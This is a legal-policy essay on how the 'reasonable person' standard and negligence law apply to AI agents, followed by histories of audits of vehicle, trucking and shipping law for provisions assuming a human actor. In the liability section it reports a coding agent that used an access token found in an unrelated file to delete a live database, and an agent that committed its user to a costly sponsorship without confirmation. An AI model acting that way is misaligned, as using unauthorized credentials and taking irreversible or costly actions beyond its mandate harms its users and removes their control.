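Courts expect only what humans can do. They compare a child with other children of the same age, and they do not expect a blind pedestrian to see. They also do not expect a driver to react in a hundredth of a second or a clerk to reread 10,000 pages in a morning. The law assumes these human limits, and no statute needed to mention them. An AI agent may not share them, but it makes mistakes that careful people rarely make, such as citing a court case that doesn't exist.

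### How much care is enough

The American judge Learned Hand expressed the required level of care as a formula in *United States v Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while the man in charge of it was ashore, where he had been for 21 hours. Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if:

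B < P × L

Courts seldom have the numbers to apply the formula, and English judges weigh the same factors without it. But the formula shows why the required care can rise when checking becomes cheaper.

Suppose a company that manages rented flats leaves tenants' overnight messages until morning. One in 500,000 of these messages describes the early signs of carbon monoxide poisoning, and the tenant who sent it will suffer serious harm before anyone reads it. If that harm amounts to $2 million, the expected loss is $4 per message. Paying someone to read the messages overnight would cost $12 per message, so under the formula the company isn't negligent if it lets them wait.

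Now suppose an AI agent can read each message for 2 cents. It catches three out of four dangerous messages, and for one message in 100 it wakes a manager unnecessarily, which costs $30. The burden is 32 cents per message, and the precaution prevents $3 of expected loss. A company that still lets the messages wait omits a precaution worth about nine times its cost.

A company can't avoid this result by going without an agent if a reasonable company would have one. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an industry-led group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, took a similar view of professionals in its July 2026 statement on AI harms. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) repeats the UKJT's example of a solicitor who fails to advise a client to consider an AI tool for reviewing large volumes of documents.

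The agent will still miss one dangerous message in four. If the company chose and tested it carefully, a tenant harmed by a miss may have no claim. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't remove the risk that agents pose to third parties. The formula was never meant to remove every risk, but people have usually been able to see why a careful person's accident happened. The remaining risk may be harder to accept when it comes from errors no person would make.

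### Three questions in one word

In late April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, ran into a problem with its credentials. According to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), the agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the live database. Suppose a rental business lost bookings as a result, and a court had to decide whether anyone had failed to take reasonable care.

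The court would have to decide whose conduct to judge. PocketOS deployed the agent, Cursor supplied it, and it ran on Anthropic's Claude model. A reasonable deployer might have kept the token out of the agent's reach, a reasonable supplier might have required confirmation before a deletion, and a reasonable model developer might have trained the model not to use credentials that nobody had given it. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* summarises the UKJT's view that developers of narrowly targeted applications and careless users are likely to be liable. The developer of a general-purpose model usually won't be liable for uses that were unforeseeable or that others had not tested enough. Some deployers, such as hospital trusts, owe a duty that they can't delegate, so a fault in a supplier's diagnostic tool doesn't excuse a trust from its duty to patients.

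A second question is what to compare that conduct with. A human engineer who deleted a live database with a borrowed token would obviously be careless, but it's less clear whether PocketOS was careless compared with other small software companies using coding agents that spring.

The court would also have to decide what the defendant could have foreseen, which depends on how the court describes the event. Hardly anyone would have predicted that the agent would open that file and delete that volume, but many people could have predicted that an agent with access to live credentials might destroy data. English courts often accept the broader description. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a boy was burned when a paraffin lamp that workmen had left unattended exploded in a way nobody could have expected. The defendant was still liable because burns were foreseeable.

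Mandagere reports the UKJT's view that a claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the manner of failure genuinely difficult to predict. But the UKJT also compares an autonomous AI to a child, whose deliberate act usually doesn't free a careless adult from responsibility. American juries may be stricter with defendants. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy warns that jurors may treat unexpected AI conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards.

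### What to compare an agent with

Courts have mostly judged the company behind a system by what a reasonable company in its position would have done. In a Georgia case that ended in May 2025, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement. According to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, the court found no evidence of what "a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position" would have done differently. Knowing that ChatGPT makes mistakes did not by itself make OpenAI negligent, since otherwise nobody could run a language model, however carefully. Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* quotes the court's finding that OpenAI exercised reasonable care through its "industry-leading efforts" to reduce false output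 and its repeated warnings to users.

The Hangzhou Internet Court reasoned similarly in December 2025. A chatbot had given a man false information about a university campus and promised him 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) reports that the court cleared the provider because it had used the industry's usual technical measures and clearly warned users. Providers of medical or counselling services would have to do more.

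Both systems answered questions rather than carrying out tasks, so neither case involved an AI agent. No court appears to have applied the standard to one yet. According to the Law Gazette, the UKJT found no sign that courts in England had applied negligence law to AI failures of any kind.

Goldman objects that a company as dominant as OpenAI practically sets its own industry standard. Judges don't have to accept that standard, though. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court held tug owners liable for not having working radios, which would have warned of a storm, even though most tugs had none. But a claimant who wants a court to reject industry practice needs evidence, and Walters didn't challenge OpenAI's expert.

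Another approach is to imagine a human employee in the agent's place. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) points out that a company would be liable for errors in summaries written by people it had hired, and argues that the law should treat AI agents the same way. The law firm Laytons objects that AI has no human comparator. The objection is serious for an agent that does something no employee ever did, such as watching 50,000 accounts at once, but less so for one that answers customers or books flights. A human comparator also sets too low a standard for an agent that can check things with far less effort than a person.

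The law professor Ryan Abbott addresses this last problem in *The Reasonable Robot* (2020). Abbott would first hold suppliers of safer-than-human machines liable for negligence, rather than strictly liable, when a machine causes an injury that a reasonable person would have avoided. Once machines are reliably safer than people, they would become the standard, and a human who did worse than a reasonable machine could be negligent. One objection is that nobody knows which machine counts as reasonable, especially when new models come out every few months. Abbott suggests looking at the customary, average or safest technology in the industry, but these could set three different standards. The proposal is also hard on people who can't afford the machine. Hand's formula can help them a little, because the cost of buying and running the machine counts as part of the burden.

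Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard, in *Acting with AI* (2026), avoids having to imagine a careful machine by listing what the agent's developer must build. The agent must describe any high-risk act and get confirmation before doing it. It must show how certain it is and what its sources are, check periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep records that nobody can secretly alter. In one of Yao's examples, a user asked his agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. A confirmation step would probably have prevented this.

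A court can inspect an agent's code and logs more easily than it can decide whether an output was reasonable. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) similarly treats an AI's safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. But a safeguard can exist without working. Yao admits that users may get used to confirmation requests, and that the companies most likely to be liable control the logs. Yao therefore argues that courts should hold missing logs against those companies. English courts have a similar power to treat a claimant's evidence generously when the defendant's own breach made proof difficult.

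Product liability is meant to make the maker of a defective product pay for the harm it causes, however careful the maker was. This would help the tenant whose message the agent missed, if a court counted the agent as a product and the miss as a defect. Courts disagree about whether AI systems are products. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* describes a US ruling that treated a chatbot as a product and let the claims proceed, whereas the Hangzhou court classed generative AI as a service. In English law, software on its own probably isn't a product for this purpose, although the Law Commission plans to review the point. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

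The law often relies on reasonableness even here. In many American states, a claimant who says a product's design is defective must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. In *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) go further and propose strict or no-fault schemes for harms in which nobody can separate the human's contribution from the machine's. These schemes would compensate more victims, but developers would pay for some harms they could do little to prevent.

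### When an AI agent reads the notice

Courts also use the reasonable person to decide what words mean and whether someone should have noticed them. English judges interpret a contract as a reasonable person with the parties' background knowledge would understand it. American courts can hold website visitors to terms they never read if the visitors showed agreement and the page gave notice that a reasonably prudent user would have seen. Consumer protection law usually judges whether an advertisement is misleading by its effect on a reasonable consumer. These tests all assume a reader with human eyesight and patience.

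In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) imagines a start-up whose agent collects data from websites, and asks whether the agent complied with their terms of service. Suppose one site links to its terms in pale grey letters at the bottom of the page. A court might well decide that a human visitor had no fair notice of the terms. The agent reads the page's underlying text, so the colour makes no difference to it. A warning that appears only in a picture could have the opposite result, because a person would see it but an agent that reads only text would not.

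It's also unclear whether the user has notice of what the agent reads. A human agent's knowledge usually counts as the principal's, but an AI agent is not an agent in that legal sense. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act treats an electronic record as received even if no individual is aware of it, but receiving a record is not the same as having fair notice of its terms. People could escape any site's terms by sending software if nothing it read counted as notice to them, but counting everything would let a site hide a harsh term in white text on a white background, where only software would find it. Courts could instead ask whether the site displayed the term openly, in a form that a reasonably designed agent would recognise and report to its user.

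Misleading advertising raises a similar problem. A shop might show a compulsory fee on its web page but leave it out of the price data that shopping agents use. A reasonable consumer who read the page would not be misled, but the buyer, who used an agent, never saw it. A court could still protect the buyer by asking whether relying on the agent was reasonable.

Courts already differ on when people may rely on what an AI system tells them. The tribunal in *Moffatt* saw no reason why customers should have to double-check one part of a website against another. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a June ruling in which a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check for themselves. In the Walters case, however, the court held that a reasonable reader who had seen the warnings would not have taken ChatGPT's output as fact without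 trying to verify it. Some of this difference comes from the facts, since Air Canada was describing its own fares, while the journalist in Walters already doubted what ChatGPT had written. More rulings are likely, since a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck's defamation claims over Google's Bard chatbot proceed in July 2026 (Claims Journal, 2026).

Suppose Moffatt had sent an AI agent to ask about the fare. The agent could have followed the link and found the contradiction in a second. By Hand's reasoning, not checking looks careless when checking takes so little effort, so a passenger who used an agent might lose a claim that a passenger who typed the question themselves would win. The airline would then have less reason to correct its chatbot, although it could also do so easily. A court could avoid this result by asking whether the passenger was reasonable to leave the booking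 to an agent, rather than whether the agent was reasonable to trust the chatbot.

### Whether "reasonable" needs an audit at all

The UKJT concludes that English common law can deal with AI harms, and that there is "no conceptual reason" why negligence cannot apply to them. History supports this view, since courts applied the reasonable person standard to cars and aircraft without waiting for Parliament to redefine "reasonable". A fixed rule about AI agents might also be out of date within a year. Deleting or replacing "reasonable" throughout a legal code would therefore be a mistake.

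But courts decide what a flexible word like "reasonable" requires only after someone has been harmed, has sued and has not settled. Until then, a developer has to guess how much testing is enough. Corporate Compliance Insights notes that the United States has no federal benchmark for reasonable care. Even if a statute bars the defence that the AI acted on its own, a court still has to decide who should have taken which precaution. The chatbot cases also show that judges can apply the same word to similar systems and put the burden of checking on different people.

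Whittaker lists subjects that the UKJT's statement leaves out, including contract formation, data protection and the use of AI by public authorities. The statement therefore offers no guidance on, for example, how to apply a benefits statute that gives a claimant "reasonable" time to answer a letter when the claimant's AI agent opened the letter and filed it without telling anyone.

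## How road and shipping law were audited for a missing human

Self-driving cars and crewless ships gave governments an early reason to search their laws for provisions that assume a human driver or crew. In "How Governments Can Promote Automated Driving" (2017), the American law professor Bryant Walker Smith proposed that governments carry out legal audits to identify every statute and regulation that could apply adversely or ambiguously to automated driving. A New York statute that required drivers to keep at least one hand on the wheel applied adversely, because automated driving is meant to let people take their hands off it. A rule against leaving a car unattended applies ambiguously, because it's unclear whether software can attend to a car.

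Smith had already done much of this reading for an earlier article, "Automated Vehicles Are Probably Legal in the United States". It covered the 1949 Geneva Convention on Road Traffic, federal regulations and the vehicle codes of all 50 states, and Smith reasoned that the law generally permits what it doesn't prohibit. Carmakers and police officers need a firmer answer than "probably", which is a good argument for an audit. But Smith's definition mainly covers rules that obstruct automated driving or leave its legal status in doubt. It doesn't clearly include rules that stop protecting people when there is no human driver. Several of the audits began with the same focus, and at least one had to broaden it later.

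### Two scans of the vehicle standards

In August 2015 NHTSA hired the Volpe Center, a research centre within the US Department of Transportation, to review the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. Anita Kim and three colleagues there went through the standards twice and published their review in March 2016. NHTSA's *Removing Regulatory Barriers for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2018) reprints its summary.

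The first pass was a search for any stated or implied reference to a human driver, including the word "driver", the driver's seat, and any control or display that a driver had to see, reach or work by hand or foot. Numerous standards contained such references. A reference alone doesn't show that a rule will cause trouble, because a self-driving car may still have a driver's seat and the usual controls.

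For the second pass, the team invented 13 vehicle concepts, ranging from cars with limited automation to driverless vehicles with unusual cabins, and compared the standards with them. American carmakers certify their own vehicles instead of waiting for government approval, so the team asked whether a manufacturer would struggle to certify each concept under the existing text.

For vehicles of conventional design, they flagged only 2 of the 63 standards. One was the brake standard, which refers to a "foot control". The other, on theft and rollaway, says a car must not leave "park" unless the key is in the starting system, and it was unclear whether a code sent from a phone counted as a key. For vehicles without driver controls, they flagged 32, including the standards on wipers, rear visibility, tyre-pressure warnings and seat-belt warnings.

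The share of standards with a possible problem therefore rose from about 3 percent to 51 percent because the team imagined different vehicles, although the law and the reviewers were the same. An audit that considered only ordinary cars with added sensors would have reported that the standards needed almost no work. By 2018, NHTSA had noticed that the standards also assumed every vehicle would have at least one person in it, which is more basic than assuming a human driver. A delivery vehicle might have nobody inside to protect in a crash.

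The team flagged any standard that might need a closer look, so the 32 conflicts it counted are only suspected. They are also limited to possible obstacles to certification. The team included the foot brake, for example, but the summary does not mention that the pedal is useful to first responders, which AAMVA pointed out ten years later.

A larger gap is that the standards contain no provision on how well a vehicle drives itself. They had never needed one, because the federal agency regulated equipment while the states tested and licensed drivers. When software drives, neither set of rules provides a test of its driving. Searching the equipment rules for the word "driver" can't reveal this gap, because driver testing was covered by state law.

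### Software as the driver

Volpe finished its review before NHTSA answered Google's letter in February 2016, so the review did not consider the answer. NHTSA treated the software as the driver and accepted that, in a variety of standards, the left front seat could count as the driver's position. But it added that this "does not end the inquiry or determine the result".

The difficulty was checking compliance. NHTSA reasoned that a manufacturer can't validly certify that a vehicle meets a requirement if the agency has no suitable way to verify it. Many of the existing tests need a human or manual controls. In the test for electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids, a machine turns the steering wheel through a set pattern, so a car without a steering wheel can't take the test even if it holds the road well. Human test drivers carry out the braking tests, so a car that only software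 can drive needs another way to receive the instruction to brake.

A new test might also be easy to cheat. NHTSA gave the example of a course on which pedestrians and cyclists always appear in the same places at the same times. A manufacturer could program the car to stop at those places and times, even if its sensors detected no one.

NHTSA reinterpreted the word "driver" in less than three months, but most of the work remained. In 2018 the agency said it would have to amend the standards "in most instances", and it asked the public whether some requirements should apply to driverless vehicles at all. For example, it asked whether a warning about low tyre pressure should be visible to passengers, go to the software, or be dropped if nobody inside can drive. It also asked whether an emergency stop button would change the answer, since a passenger who can stop the car has some use for a warning.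 These questions were better than Volpe's for deciding what to do with a provision, because they started from the need that each requirement served.

### Trucking rules and five possible drivers

The federal trucking rules govern people as well as equipment, so the missing human causes more trouble there. Perlman, Bogard and colleagues (2018) carried out this second Volpe audit in *Review of the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Regulations for Automated Commercial Vehicles*. Four reviewers each read the full regulations and then examined about half of them closely, so that two reviewers covered every part.

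The reviewers again used 13 concepts, in three groups. In the first, a human still drives some of the time. In the second, a technician rides in the truck to look after the cargo and equipment but doesn't normally drive. In the third, nobody needs to be on board, and someone in a control room supervises one or more trucks. For each concept, the reviewers asked whether a trucking company could comply with a rule and whether an inspector could enforce it. They also flagged rules that would add costs without improving safety.

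Most of the answers turned on the word "driver", which the regulations define as "any person who operates any commercial motor vehicle". Perlman and colleagues listed five candidates: the technician on board, the automated system, the company that made it, the remote supervisor, and a human and an automated system together. The company is a plausible candidate because "person" in these rules includes a corporation. The choice makes a great difference to what the rules require:

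| Rule | If the software is the driver | If the remote supervisor is the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on working hours | Can apply, but software doesn't get tired | Makes sense, as it does for air traffic controllers |
| Ban on alcohol and drugs | Has no meaning | Makes sense |
| Training and licensing | Hard to translate into tests for software | Can apply, though the supervisor may never drive |
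| Checking the cargo within the first 50 miles | Impossible without special equipment | Impossible from a control room without special equipment |

No choice of driver makes all of these rules work. The alcohol rule serves no purpose if the software is the driver, and if the supervisor is the driver, that person has to learn to reverse a lorry. Neither choice satisfies the cargo rule, which requires someone to be at the truck. Perlman and colleagues suggest that depot staff or remote sensors might serve the purpose of some inspections, but that would probably require reinterpreting or amending the rule.

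Reviewing the law concept by concept also revealed assumptions that no search for "driver" would find. When regulators rate a trucking company's safety, they count crashes in which a vehicle suffers "disabling damage" and has to be towed away. A human can usually drive off with a dented bumper, but the same dent may damage a fragile sensor and leave a driverless truck unable to move, so its owner could get a worse safety record from the same collision. Similarly, time spent in a truck's sleeping berth doesn't count as safety-sensitive work, because the rule assumes somebody else is driving or the truck has stopped. It isn't clear how the rule applies to a technician who sleeps while the truck drives itself.

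This audit went further than the 2016 review by also looking for loopholes. The trucking rules don't appear to require a truck to have a human driver, though they specify at length what a human driver must do. A truck with nobody in it might therefore break many of these rules or fall outside them, depending on how one reads "driver". Perlman and colleagues identified several areas where new rules might be needed, including driving qualifications for automated systems and qualifications for people in the new jobs.

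The law also changed during the review. The reviewers downloaded the regulations on 10 October 2016, then had to review five parts again after two new rules in December. When the review came out in 2018, the trucking regulator was only beginning to ask the public about barriers, as Land Line's *Report reveals regulatory barriers for commercial vehicle automated system* noted. The regulator was still asking the public preliminary questions in 2023.

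### Fifteen state codes

American states control driving licences, vehicle registration and the rules of the road. The National Academies' *Implications of Connected and Automated Driving Systems, Vol. 2* (2018) describes an audit of 15 state codes and the Uniform Vehicle Code, a model law that states have adopted to varying degrees. Five of the states had passed detailed laws on automated driving by November 2016. Five had hosted tests but generally lacked such laws, and five had done little or nothing. The auditors picked the last group partly for its varied terrain, which proved useful because the rules of the road vary with local conditions such as livestock, farm vehicles and mountain curves.

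The team first asked whether state law stood in the way of automated vehicles. As they read, they decided that this was too narrow, so they also asked whether the law exempts automated vehicles from duties that human drivers have, prevents people who can't drive from benefiting from the vehicles, or imposes requirements that have become pointless. An audit that looked only for barriers would miss the duty to yield to blind pedestrians, because that duty doesn't obstruct a self-driving car. But the car might not recognise that a pedestrian is blind, so the rule could fail to protect the people it is meant for.

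To keep the work manageable, the lead author, Wendy Wagner, first read all the section titles in each code and set aside those that looked irrelevant, which removed between a third and a half of each code. Wagner and another lawyer, Susanna Gallun, then read the rest for 11 states using a list of trigger words and concepts, and trained law students did the same for the other four. Together they examined well over 5,000 provisions. When in doubt, they included a provision, because they preferred a false alarm to a miss. Legislators, officials and academics commented on the draft, and staff at Virginia's motor vehicle department reviewed all of it in about a month.

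The audit found some ordinary rules that clearly assume a human driver. Most of the states restricted television screens that the driver can see. Virginia had recently changed its rule to allow them while an automated system is properly engaged, which gave other states a model. The audit also found that states such as Texas, where companies were actively testing vehicles, had codes not much different from those of states that had ignored the subject, so the tests were proceeding under laws whose drafters had presumably not anticipated them.

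The team did not measure how often two readers agreed on the same text, saying that precision seemed less essential in a survey of the landscape. That is defensible for a survey, but it leaves no way to estimate how much the readers missed. Suppose two people read one code independently. One flags 80 provisions and the other 60, and 48 appear on both lists. The second reader caught 48 of the first reader's 80, or 60 percent. If the second reader also caught 60 percent of all the relevant provisions in the code, there are 100 in total. Together the readers found 92, so they missed about 8. Real readers tend to overlook the same obscure provisions, so the true number would probably be higher.

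The National Academies audit also acknowledges that legislatures sometimes put exceptions in strange places, occasionally on purpose. The first sorting could therefore have discarded an exception filed under an unlikely title. The auditors did not examine criminal law or whether wholly new statutes were needed.

### Australia's 716 barriers

Australia's National Transport Commission, which advises the country's governments on transport law, reported 716 potential barriers to automated vehicles in 2016. Comparing this total with Volpe's 32 doesn't show which country's law was less ready. Volpe counted whole standards, and a single standard can contain many separate requirements. Australian states and territories also enact their own versions of the national model road rules, so the same assumption of a human driver can appear in several statutes.

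Many of the problems involved a few concepts, particularly "driver" and "control". Under one of the model road rules, a driver must have "proper control" of the vehicle, and nobody had needed to specify whether a person could have it with both hands off the wheel. The Commission addressed part of this in 2017 with guidelines to help police apply the rule to partially automated cars. In 2018, transport ministers agreed to pursue a national law specifically for self-driving cars instead of correcting the existing provisions separately.

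One law that says who is responsible when the automated system is driving can deal with many entries on such a list. But those fixes then all depend on that law being passed, and the federal government was still consulting on a national safety law in 2024. The list of 716 entries helped show ministers how widespread the problem was, but they didn't treat each entry as a separate amendment.

### Ten years of repairs to the US standards

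In the United States, NHTSA needed new wording and test procedures before it could replace the old text, and it commissioned the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute to develop them. In early 2018 it expected results for many of the standards within 12 months. *FMVSS Considerations for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (Blanco, Chaka and colleagues, 2020) covered the first 12 standards. The fourth and final volume came out on 11 December 2025, according to *NHTSA moves to modernize safety standards for automated vehicles* (Telematics Wire, 2025).

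NHTSA says that the project examined 81 standards, but only 63 of these were separate standards. The four volumes cover 12, 18, 28 and 23 items, which add up to 81, but 17 are repeats. For example, the standard on objects that push into the windscreen area in a crash appears in three volumes. One more item is the opening part of the regulations, which contains definitions such as that of "driver" and is not a standard. Volpe had also found 63 standards to review, but the match is partly a coincidence, because the standard on the sounds that electric cars must make dates from December 2016, after Volpe had finished.

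The researchers returned to some standards to study unconventional seating or another kind of test, so the figure of 81 doesn't mean that they found 18 standards Volpe had overlooked.

NHTSA made the first amendments in March 2022. It excluded from its occupant-protection standards any vehicle designed never to carry people, and it added a definition of "manually operated driving controls". Its 2026 proposals use that definition to make exceptions for vehicles without such controls, so the agency doesn't have to decide in each standard who or what the driver is.

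The standards that help to prevent crashes took longer. Since 2018 NHTSA had listed a single large rulemaking for them, and in 2025 it added smaller ones on individual standards. National Law Review, a legal news site, suggests that the smaller rulemakings may speed up work on the standards that are easier to revise. In 2026 NHTSA proposed changes to six of the standards, which cover gear displays, windscreen defrosting, wipers, tyre placards, brakes and lighting. All six were among the 32 that Volpe had flagged a decade earlier.

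The plans for wipers and defrosters show what the extra research could add. In a report to Congress, NHTSA (2026) describes an exception only for vehicles that have neither manual controls nor outward-facing cameras or sensors behind the windscreen. A car without a human driver would still need wipers and defrosters if it had such cameras or sensors, because they also need a clear view through the glass.

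The same report mentions research on whether an airbag could injure a child in what used to be the driver's seat. The airbag's designers could assume that anyone behind the wheel was old enough to drive, but in a vehicle without a steering wheel, a six-year-old may sit there. An auditor could find this seat by searching for the word "driver", but would need to imagine a journey in the vehicle to realize that a child might be sitting in it.

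The lighting proposal of October 2026 would limit certain requirements for turn signals, hazard lights and headlight controls to vehicles with manual controls. It would also allow cyan lamps that show when nobody inside is expected to watch the road. EconoTimes' *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps* (2026) reports that NHTSA has too little information to require the lamps and hasn't measured any safety benefit. Other road users can usually look at a human driver to guess what a car will do. No standard had to require that the driver's face be visible, so a text search would not have listed it as something the law relied on.

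None of the six changes was final on 3 December 2026. That day, 凤凰网's *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地，特斯拉Cybercab合规路径将明确* (2026), a Chinese news report, quoted NHTSA's head as hoping to issue the final rules soon. More than 11 years had passed since the agency hired Volpe, though the audit itself had taken about seven months.

Companies put cars without manual controls on the road before the rules were revised, so the cars' legality depended on exemptions and on each manufacturer's own reading of the old text. Zoox, which makes such a vehicle, got a federal exemption for the ones it was running on public roads. Tesla certified its Cybercab as compliant without asking for an exemption, although the car has no steering wheel, pedals or outside mirrors. According to 凤凰网, NHTSA opened an investigation into that decision in September 2026, the same week that Tesla began carrying passengers in the car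 in Austin. Carscoops' *The Feds Might Let Robotaxis Skip The Steering Wheel* (2026) recalls that the chair of Tesla's board had said a year earlier that the company would fit a wheel and pedals if it had to.

NHTSA is also developing its first standard for how well an automated system drives. The tests would place a vehicle in realistic traffic, with many other vehicles and pedestrians that testers can rearrange. In 2018 the agency worried that a car could be programmed for the test, and varying the scene should make that harder. The standard would begin to fill the largest gap left by the absence of a human driver, which the audits of existing wording had done little to identify.

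### The shipping conventions

In international shipping law, the counterpart of the driver is the ship's master, usually called the captain, whose role is older and more powerful. The master commands the crew and has personal duties under several treaties. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, reviewed its safety treaties between 2018 and 2021 to see how they would apply to autonomous ships. The review included the conventions on safety of life at sea, collisions and the training of seafarers.

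The IMO defined four degrees of autonomy for ships. At the first degree, seafarers are on board and software supports their decisions or runs some processes. At the second, people elsewhere control the ship, but seafarers on board can take over. At the third, people elsewhere control the ship and nobody is on board. At the fourth, the ship's operating system makes decisions and acts by itself.

Countries volunteered to review particular treaties, and other countries could comment on their work. For each degree of autonomy, the reviewers put the provisions into one of four categories:

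- A: the provision applies to autonomous ships and prevents them from operating.
- B: it applies, doesn't prevent them and needs no action.
- C: it applies and doesn't prevent them, but may need amendment or clarification, or may contain gaps.
- D: it doesn't apply to them.

The second stage was to choose a remedy. Under remedy I, states would rely on an equivalent arrangement that the treaty already allowed, or agree on how to interpret it. Remedy II was to amend the treaty, and remedy III was to write a new one. Remedy IV meant that none of these was needed.

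The duty to help people in distress shows how the answers can change with the degree of autonomy. The safety convention says that the master of a ship in a position to help must proceed to the people in danger with all speed. On a ship of the first or second degree, the duty works much as it always has. If nobody is on board, someone ashore may be able to send the ship, but it isn't clear whether that person is the master or what help an empty ship could give. On a fully autonomous ship, the duty may fall on nobody. Nothing in the provision prevents such a ship from sailing, so an audit that looked only for barriers would miss this gap, which reviewers could record under Category C.

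The four degrees were less satisfactory because they combine whether people are on board with whether people or software make the decisions. A ship whose software makes the decisions while a crew stands by doesn't fit neatly into any of them. The IMO also recognised that one ship might operate at different degrees during a single voyage. A crew might control the ship as it leaves harbour and software might take over at sea, so the treatment of a provision could change mid-voyage.

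Relying on volunteers spread the work and brought in national experts. But different teams judged different treaties, and a country that hopes to build autonomous ships has some interest in finding few obstacles. Comments from other countries were the main protection against both problems. As with the American state codes, a provision that the first reviewers missed would be found only if someone else read it.

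The review repeatedly found that the meaning of "master", "crew" and "responsible person" was unclear, especially for ships of the third and fourth degrees of autonomy. The reviewers also needed to know whether a remote operator counts as a seafarer and what a control centre on land must be able to do. Amending each treaty separately could have produced different answers, so the IMO preferred to write a single code for autonomous ships.

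The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea requires each ship to be in the charge of a master and officers with appropriate qualifications. The International Maritime Organization can't amend that convention, so the new code would have to be consistent with it.

The IMO adopted the code in May 2026 for cargo ships. It calls for a human master who is responsible for the ship, whatever its degree of autonomy. The master no longer has to be on board, but must have the means to intervene when necessary. Because a human keeps the role, duties such as rescue still belong to a person. NHTSA, by contrast, let software take the role of driver in cars, and then had to work out which of the driver's duties software could perform.

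A person can hold the title of master and still be unable to do the job. A master on land can't walk down to the hold to see why an alarm has gone off, and the means to intervene are of little use if the connection fails or the master is watching too many other ships. The code is also voluntary, so it binds a ship only if the country whose flag the ship flies chooses to apply it. The IMO plans a binding version by 2030, to take effect in 2032, 14 years after the review began.

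## Government-wide reviews and computer searches of statutes

The road and shipping audits each covered one field of law. AI agents can sign leases, write to investors and prepare tax returns, so an audit for them would have to cover most of a legal code. The United States Code alone has about 33 million words. A government can shorten the work by asking the public which provisions cause trouble, or by searching the text by computer. Officials in the United States have tried both, but not to find every provision that assumes a human actor.

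### The White House request for information

The closest thing so far to a general audit for AI is a request for information from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), published in the Federal Register (2025) on 26 September. The administration's AI Action Plan had called for it in July. The request asked the public to identify federal statutes, regulations, guidance, forms and procedures that "unnecessarily hinder" the development or use of AI. OSTP explained that most federal rules predate modern AI and often assume that people operate the systems they govern. It listed five such assumptions:

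- Someone can trace a decision and the reasons for it to a human.
- Legal responsibility rests with humans, or with identifiable points of decision in an organisation.
- People supervise a process, review it or can step in.
- Data rules need not allow for the scale on which AI systems collect and reuse data.
- Whatever regulators test and approve is a fixed product or a service delivered by humans, and does not keep learning afterwards.

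The first three concern a human actor directly. The others are mainly about older technology, so the request is broader and less focused than an audit for AI agents.

OSTP also sorted the barriers into five categories and suggested remedies for three of them:

| Category | What it covers | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory mismatch | Rules built around humans whose goals AI could still meet | Waivers, exemptions, pilot programmes, conditional approvals, temporary experimental powers |
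| Structural incompatibility | Rules that cannot accommodate AI, such as those requiring a human decision-maker | New legislation or a thorough rewriting of the regulations |
| Lack of clarity | Rules that plausibly cover AI but leave people unsure how to comply | Official guidance, interpretive rules, standards, statements of enforcement priorities |
| Direct hindrance | Rules aimed at AI itself, such as guidance that stops federal staff using it | None |
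| Organisational factors | Untrained staff, or agencies unaware of the powers they have | None |

The first two categories cover provisions that block a lawful use of an AI agent, and the third covers unclear provisions. No category covers a duty that falls on nobody when an agent acts, or a rule that an agent satisfies only in form. Such failures don't hinder AI and may make it cheaper to deploy. OSTP listed liability among its five assumptions, but its six questions to the public were all about barriers.

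OSTP asked the public to name provisions instead of searching the code itself. It gave people a month, asked for citations where possible, and received 793 comments. This method takes little effort and draws on knowledge that can't be gained by reading the code, because a company that failed to get a product approved can say exactly which clause stopped it. But it finds only the provisions that somebody has a reason to report.

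### What the comments named

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Response to OSTP’s Request for Information on Regulatory Reform for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers state AI laws, building permits for data centres, government procurement and visas, which have little to do with who is acting. A few of its other requests do involve assumptions about humans or paper. The Chamber wants to drop requirements for manual controls in highly automated cars, let drug companies send prescribing information electronically, and revise the Food and Drug Administration's rules on electronic signatures, which date from the late 1990s. The last two requests are left over from the move away from paper.

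The Chamber also objects to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's requirement that lenders give specific reasons when they refuse credit. Complex models often can't produce reasons that a person can follow, so the Chamber proposes a "safe harbor" for lenders that use them under internal controls. The requirement is a barrier for lenders, but the stated reason may be the only way for an applicant to discover that a mistake in the file caused the refusal.

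One of the Chamber's proposals would require proof of intent, not just unequal results, in discrimination claims over AI models. This would add an assumption of a human actor where the law doesn't always have one. If no person intended the result, a rejected applicant would face the same difficulty as the investors in the Law Commission's example, who relied on false statements that no employee had read.

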